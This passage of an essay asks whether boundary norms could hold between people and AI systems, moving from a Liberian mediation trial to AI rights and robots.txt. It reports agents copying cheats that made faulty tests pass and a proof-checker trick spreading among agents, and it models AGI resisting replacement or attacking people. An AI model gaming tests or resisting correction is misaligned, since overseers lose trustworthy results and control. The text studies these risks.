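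Officials nominated 246 communities in three counties, and the researchers randomly chose which would receive the training and in what order. The money ran out before the last group's turn, so 85 communities received the training and those that missed out joined the comparison group. The organisers trained more than 12,000 people, about 15 percent of adults in the chosen communities. The researchers surveyed residents after about one year and again after about three. *Engineering Informal Institutions* (Hartman, Blair and Blattman, 2018) compares the two surveys. Effects in brackets are only weakly significant.

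| Outcome | Without training, year 1 | Effect of training, year 1 | Without training, year 3 | Effect of training, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with a serious land dispute | 22.1% | no clear change | 8.7% | no clear change |
| Residents with an unresolved land dispute | 7.0% | 2 points lower | 2.4% | no clear change |
| Land disputes with threats, damage or violence | 55.4% | no clear change | 47.6% | 19 points lower |
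| Witch hunts, as reported by local leaders | 1.5% | (2.3 points higher) | 1.1% | (0.8 points lower) |

Training did not stop people from disagreeing, but after a year it had helped them settle more of their disputes, especially those over property taken during the war. After three years this effect had gone, perhaps because the trained communities had already dealt with the old cases. Even so, their remaining land disputes were about 40 percent less likely to involve threats, damage or violence. That result rests on only 353 disputes and on what residents told interviewers. The researchers doubt that people were just repeating what the trainers wanted to hear, because residents also reported things the trainers had discouraged.

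The training probably also affected people who did not attend. A quarter of those surveyed had taken part, because the researchers had deliberately included some likely trainees. If the other party to a dispute had a 15 percent chance of having been trained, about 36 percent of disputes involved at least one trained person. If only those disputes were affected, training would have had to settle about four-fifths of the ones that would otherwise have stayed unresolved to produce the whole first-year drop. Blattman and colleagues conclude from a similar calculation that untrained residents had probably changed too. This reasoning assumes that trained people had no more disputes than others, although they were somewhat more likely to own land.

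The training may have had serious side effects. Witch hunts, in which communities punish supposed witches outside the law, more than doubled in the first year, although they were rare enough that chance could explain the increase, which had disappeared by the third year. Violent strikes and protests were more common by then, but the evidence for this was also weak. Hartman and colleagues suggest that the training may have made people more willing to protest against decisions they disliked.

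After three years, residents of trained communities also felt slightly less secure in their property. These were mainly people with no family tie to the town chief, and those with a tie felt no less secure. In the first year, ethnic minorities reported no improvement in settling disputes or avoiding violence, although the estimates for them were imprecise. Both results fit Yngvesson's worry about Shasta, that settling disputes among neighbours favours people who already have influence. They also fit Karsten's history, in which custom worked worst between peoples who did not regard each other as equals.

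The trial shows that outsiders can improve how neighbours settle disputes. But the trainers built on local traditions of mediation among people who already lived together, so the trial does not show that anyone can create such customs between strangers. The programme cost $1.2 million, or $946 for each act of property destruction or violence it prevented, more than twice the average Liberian's yearly income. Hartman and colleagues suggest that radio, television or schools could spread the lessons more cheaply. A broadcast would reach more people but would lack the facilitators who lived in the villages for months and won the residents' trust.

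## Could such norms hold between people and AI systems?

The trainers in Liberia worked with villagers who already shared traditions of mediation. People and AI systems share much less, yet some AI safety researchers hope that AI systems will respect boundaries as good neighbours do. Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, uses "boundary" for any layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a family's garden fence, a computer network's firewall or a national border. Social norms help maintain some of these layers. For example, an employee should ask before hugging the boss.

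Critch's main argument concerns bargaining. When two parties deal with each other repeatedly, game theory allows a huge number of stable outcomes. Theorists often narrow these down using the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. Suppose a rancher and a farmer can earn $100 a year together from a shared well, or $40 each without it. If they split the extra $20 equally, each gets $50. If the rancher can threaten to leave the farmer with nothing, the extra is $60, and an equal split leaves the rancher with $70 and the farmer with $30. A fallback therefore gives a party little bargaining power unless something protects it from the other party. Critch suggests that boundaries can do this, because people who can safely go home can refuse a bad deal.

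On this view, whether AI causes human extinction depends largely on whether certain boundaries hold, including those around people's bodies and minds, physical territory, and computer networks. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, a post on the same question, quotes the researcher known as davidad, who hoped that a rule of preserving boundaries could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics. The rule would not help with cancer, which develops inside the body's boundary. The post argues that no finite list of such rules would ensure humanity's survival, and that following such a list could lead to a dystopia.

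Something has to keep AI systems to any such rule. The customs of ranchers, whalers and lobster fishers relied on people having lasting identities, dealing with each other repeatedly, being able to punish each other, sharing information and a culture, and having only modest stakes.

### Lasting identity and repeated dealings

Today's AI systems resemble Shasta's cattle more than its ranchers. Legally, they are property, as the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), and the companies that own them decide whether to run, change or delete them. Someone harmed by a system can complain to the company, much as a farmer would phone the owner of a stray cow. The companies are repeat players, because they deal with the same customers, websites and regulators for years and have reputations to protect.

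This fails when the victim can't tell who is responsible. Some developers publish their models, so anyone can run a copy, and an operator whom people refuse to deal with can open a new account. Suppose that crossing a line saves the operator $20 and that a new account costs $5. The victims' refusal to deal with the old account then costs the operator at most $5, so the trespass is profitable no matter how many future dealings are at stake.

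Far stronger AI systems could be even harder to identify. Salib and Goldstein warn that a system pursuing its own goals over long periods might copy itself across the internet. Its victims would have no owner to call and might not know whether the next copy they met was the one that had wronged them.

If the dealings do repeat, language models, the systems behind chatbots, can at least act like good neighbours in a game. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered them in a tournament of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which players face the same temptation as two ranchers deciding whether to maintain their fences. Against 240 well-known strategies, the models did as well as the best or better. They were cooperative and generous but retaliated against cheating, and they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy.

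Other experiments have found different levels of forgiveness in models. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) summarises studies in which models punished cheating quickly and unforgivingly, yet cooperated more often than people. The choice of model may explain some of the difference, since *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies between companies' models and from one generation to the next.

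These games show that a model can follow a reciprocal strategy, but they don't show that reciprocity would keep it from crossing a real boundary. The models played for points, and losing points does a model no harm after the game ends, whereas a rancher mends his fence because he will bear next season's losses himself. The models' training text also probably included many descriptions of this game, so the models may have repeated a familiar strategy.

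### A request that web crawlers can ignore

The nearest thing today to a boundary norm between people and automated systems is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Crawlers are programs that copy web pages automatically, and AI companies use them to collect text for training their models. The file is only a message and doesn't block anything. A crawler can ignore it, as a trespassing lobster fisher can ignore the first knot tied on their buoy.

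Large companies have mostly obeyed robots.txt. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) points out that the system depends on the good faith of whoever runs the crawler, and cites a test in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and CommonCrawl obeyed. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes a small study in which seven AI crawlers visited a site. The six whose operators had promised to obey the file did so. The seventh, Bytespider, did not, and its operator, the Chinese company ByteDance, had made no such promise.

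Compliance is weaker outside this group. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found AI crawlers in general obeyed only moderately well, partly because of spoofing, in which a crawler gives another crawler's name. Spoofing weakens the custom as a forged brand on a steer would, because the website's owner blames the wrong company. These measurements date from 2025 or earlier, and crawlers may behave differently now.

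The pattern fits the theory of repeated dealings, because the companies with the best-known names complied most. But custom may not be their only reason, as *Is Misinformation More Open?* also cites an argument that ignoring robots.txt can have legal consequences. The tests are also evidence about companies more than about AI, because a crawler obeys robots.txt when its operator has programmed it to. They don't show what an AI system would do if it chose its own way to reach a goal and needed a website that was closed to it.

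The companies' reasons to comply may be getting weaker, too. A search engine that copies a page can send the owner visitors in return. According to *terms.txt* (2026), the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 15 percent of visits without an AI-written summary and in 8 percent of visits with one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1 percent of the visits that had one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, but fewer clicks would mean website owners get less in return for being copied.

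Many owners had already begun to close their sites to AI crawlers. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text under such restrictions rose from almost none to more than 5 percent in the collections that researchers studied, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites. According to *terms.txt*, robots.txt is a way to state a preference, but people now expect it to serve as a licensing system. A Shasta farmer with the same complaint could have telephoned the neighbour and asked for help with a fence in return.

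### Sanctions against a machine

People can sanction today's AI systems through the companies that own them. They can sue the company, stop buying from it or ask a regulator to act, and the company can retrain the system or shut it down. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that this will be enough for AI agents, which take actions as well as answering questions. Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all work poorly on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, very quickly and on a large scale.

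People might be unable to sanction a far stronger system. If they can't hurt it, the harm h in the threshold c/h is zero, and no discount factor is high enough to make a selfish system keep a boundary. The convention that an intruder yields to an owner also fails, because it depends on a fight harming the intruder more than the prize would benefit it. Salib and Goldstein add that legal penalties would do little to deter a system that already expects its owner to shut it down.

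Training may lead AI systems to respect boundaries even when they expect no future meeting and fear no punishment. A rancher who thinks trespass is wrong controls his cattle even in his last season, and developers can try to give AI systems a similar disposition. Salib and Goldstein cite a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to be internally motivated to obey the law. It is hard to know, however, whether the disposition will last when circumstances change, for example when the agents around a system break the rule.

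### Shared information and a common culture

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes what an AI agent would have to learn to take part in a community's norms. It builds on work by Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast, who argue that norms last because people punish offenders even when they were not harmed, if only by criticising them or refusing to deal with them. To act together, they need a shared view of which acts deserve punishment. An AI agent would have to predict how the community would judge an act and how likely it was to be punished, and adjust its behaviour.

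The essay argues that agents should also help punish offenders. If shops begin to use AI agents to choose their suppliers, and the agents look only at price and quality, a supplier who cheats his workers or ignores court orders will face less pressure than he did from human buyers. Frank Ellis's neighbours had a similar problem, because their disapproval did him no harm as long as others would deal with him.

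Culture is a less obvious obstacle between people and AI systems than it was between settlers and Maori, who had opposite rules about who should fence. Language models learn many human ideas about property and fairness from text that people wrote. But local customs are often unwritten. A model might have learned that Maine's harbour gangs have territories, but not where the line off Bar Harbor runs or that Bar Harbor's fishers once let one popular captain cross it.

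Far stronger AI systems could know much more about people than people know about them. Neighbours can usually guess what a rancher will do, but people might not know what such a system could do or was trying to achieve. Salib and Goldstein oppose broad privacy rights for AI systems partly because two sides that misjudge each other's strength are more likely to fight.

### Learning the wrong norm

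AI agents can pick up a group's practice very quickly, even when it conflicts with their instructions. Vaid (2026) ran seventeen experiments with 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed. Their instructions were not to get round the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to make the faulty test pass.

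Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7 percent of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually labelled each piece as accepted or rejected. The table gives results from several of the experiments.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
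| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

Like Shasta's residents, the agents followed the practice around them when it differed from the written rule, but the agents' practice was the one the rule was meant to prevent. Sanctions also came too late to have much effect. A warning worked well before the system had accepted a cheat, but poorly afterwards.

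Vaid thinks the label acted as permission, and agents often cited it in their written reasoning. But the record also showed them a method that worked, which may be why many copied cheats the reviewer had rejected. Lone agents who saw a working cheat with no author or label were also more likely to cheat, though only 12 of 60 did, compared with 4 of 60 who had not seen one.

The habit depended on memory. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent. This is reassuring for bad habits, but a useful custom or the memory of a favour might fade just as easily.

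The experiments also offer some evidence that training matters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and Vaid suggests that differences in training may partly explain this. But in a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so which model behaves better may depend on the task.

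Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. No person took part, and no agent entered or took anything that belonged to somebody else. The results therefore show how agents learn rules from one another, but not how they would treat a human neighbour.

AI agents sometimes object when others cheat. The technology news site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. After the agents had genuinely solved 37 problems, one agent's trick for fooling the automatic checker spread through a shared library and helped clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected by checking for fake proofs, warning others, boycotting the trick and filing complaints, but they had no way to stop it.

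A group of OpenAI agents in 2026 may have had no members who objected to the others' bad behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. It describes agents that used exploits suggested by other agents, and reports that bad behaviour seems to have spread through the group, although how strongly is not yet clear. It suggests that the agents that discovered the group's message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and so were easier to persuade.

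### Giving AI systems something to lose

Many disputes over AI systems are still small, such as a web page copied against its owner's wishes. Salib and Goldstein are concerned with much larger stakes. They consider artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and can carry out long plans. They expect its goals to differ from people's. Its owners would then want to reprogram or replace it, and it would have reason to resist. Their model gives these payoffs, in invented units:

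| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| AI systems leave people alone | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

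A legal right not to be shut down wouldn't reliably help either. Suppose the law lets people exploit AI systems but limits how badly they can treat them, which in effect transfers some of the gain to the systems. An exploited system gets 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys only if the transfer is more than 1,000. People keep 5,000 minus the transfer. If the transfer is more than 2,000, they keep less than 3,000 and will leave the systems alone instead, but then the systems would do best to attack. The transfer must therefore be between 1,000 and 2,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the transfer would have to be more than 1,000 but less than 999, which is impossible.

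Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. In their model, each round of trade earns each side 3 units, and an attack ends trade for good. After 1,667 rounds, each side has more than the 5,000 units it could have seized by attacking. They also cite evidence that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and that Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace.

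The model leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds are needed, but it can make attack the better choice even if trade never ends. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is less than 5,000 whenever δ is below 0.9994. If there is one round a week, even a perfectly patient party does better to attack if it sees more than about a 3 percent chance each year that trade will end. If trade is worth 30 units a week, that limit rises to about 27 percent. Each side may still attack for fear that the other will, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is very valuable. They suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak, as a sign that people mean to cooperate.

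Trade also depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could still have something to sell even if AI systems were better at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would still pay an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its machines. But if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would have reason to let them starve and take their power supply.

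Even when people and AI systems would both do better by avoiding war, the terms of peace may not be neighbourly. In one of their examples, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each would prefer a peaceful deal that gave it more than 40 percent. Suppose instead that the AI systems had a 95 percent chance of winning and war would destroy only 2 percent. People could then expect 4.9 percent from fighting and the AI systems 93.1 percent, so any deal both would accept would leave people with between 4.9 and 6.9 percent.

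One objection to giving AI systems property is that it would make them more powerful, until they no longer needed to trade or feared a fight. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, and would attach duties to the rights. AI systems could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to disclose what they were doing. But these duties depend on the monitoring that Kolt doubts will work. Wyoming's cattlemen also show that people with property can end up writing the rules meant to limit them.

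Another weakness is that the model treats humanity as one player and AI systems as another. A single company or government could start a conflict for its own advantage while everyone shared the cost of lost trade. Whalers had the same problem when they kept killing young whales that would have been worth more to the whole fleet later.

Salib and Goldstein don't expect informal norms to replace these legal rights. They cite Ellickson's view that such norms work best in small communities whose members deal with each other often, and expect an economy with AGI to be much larger and more impersonal. The effort of learning the law, which put off Shasta's ranchers, may also matter less to AI systems, because they could look up the statute and the county's range map in seconds. Enforcing a claim would still be expensive, and a person or company would have to bring it, because an AI system cannot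 sue under present law.
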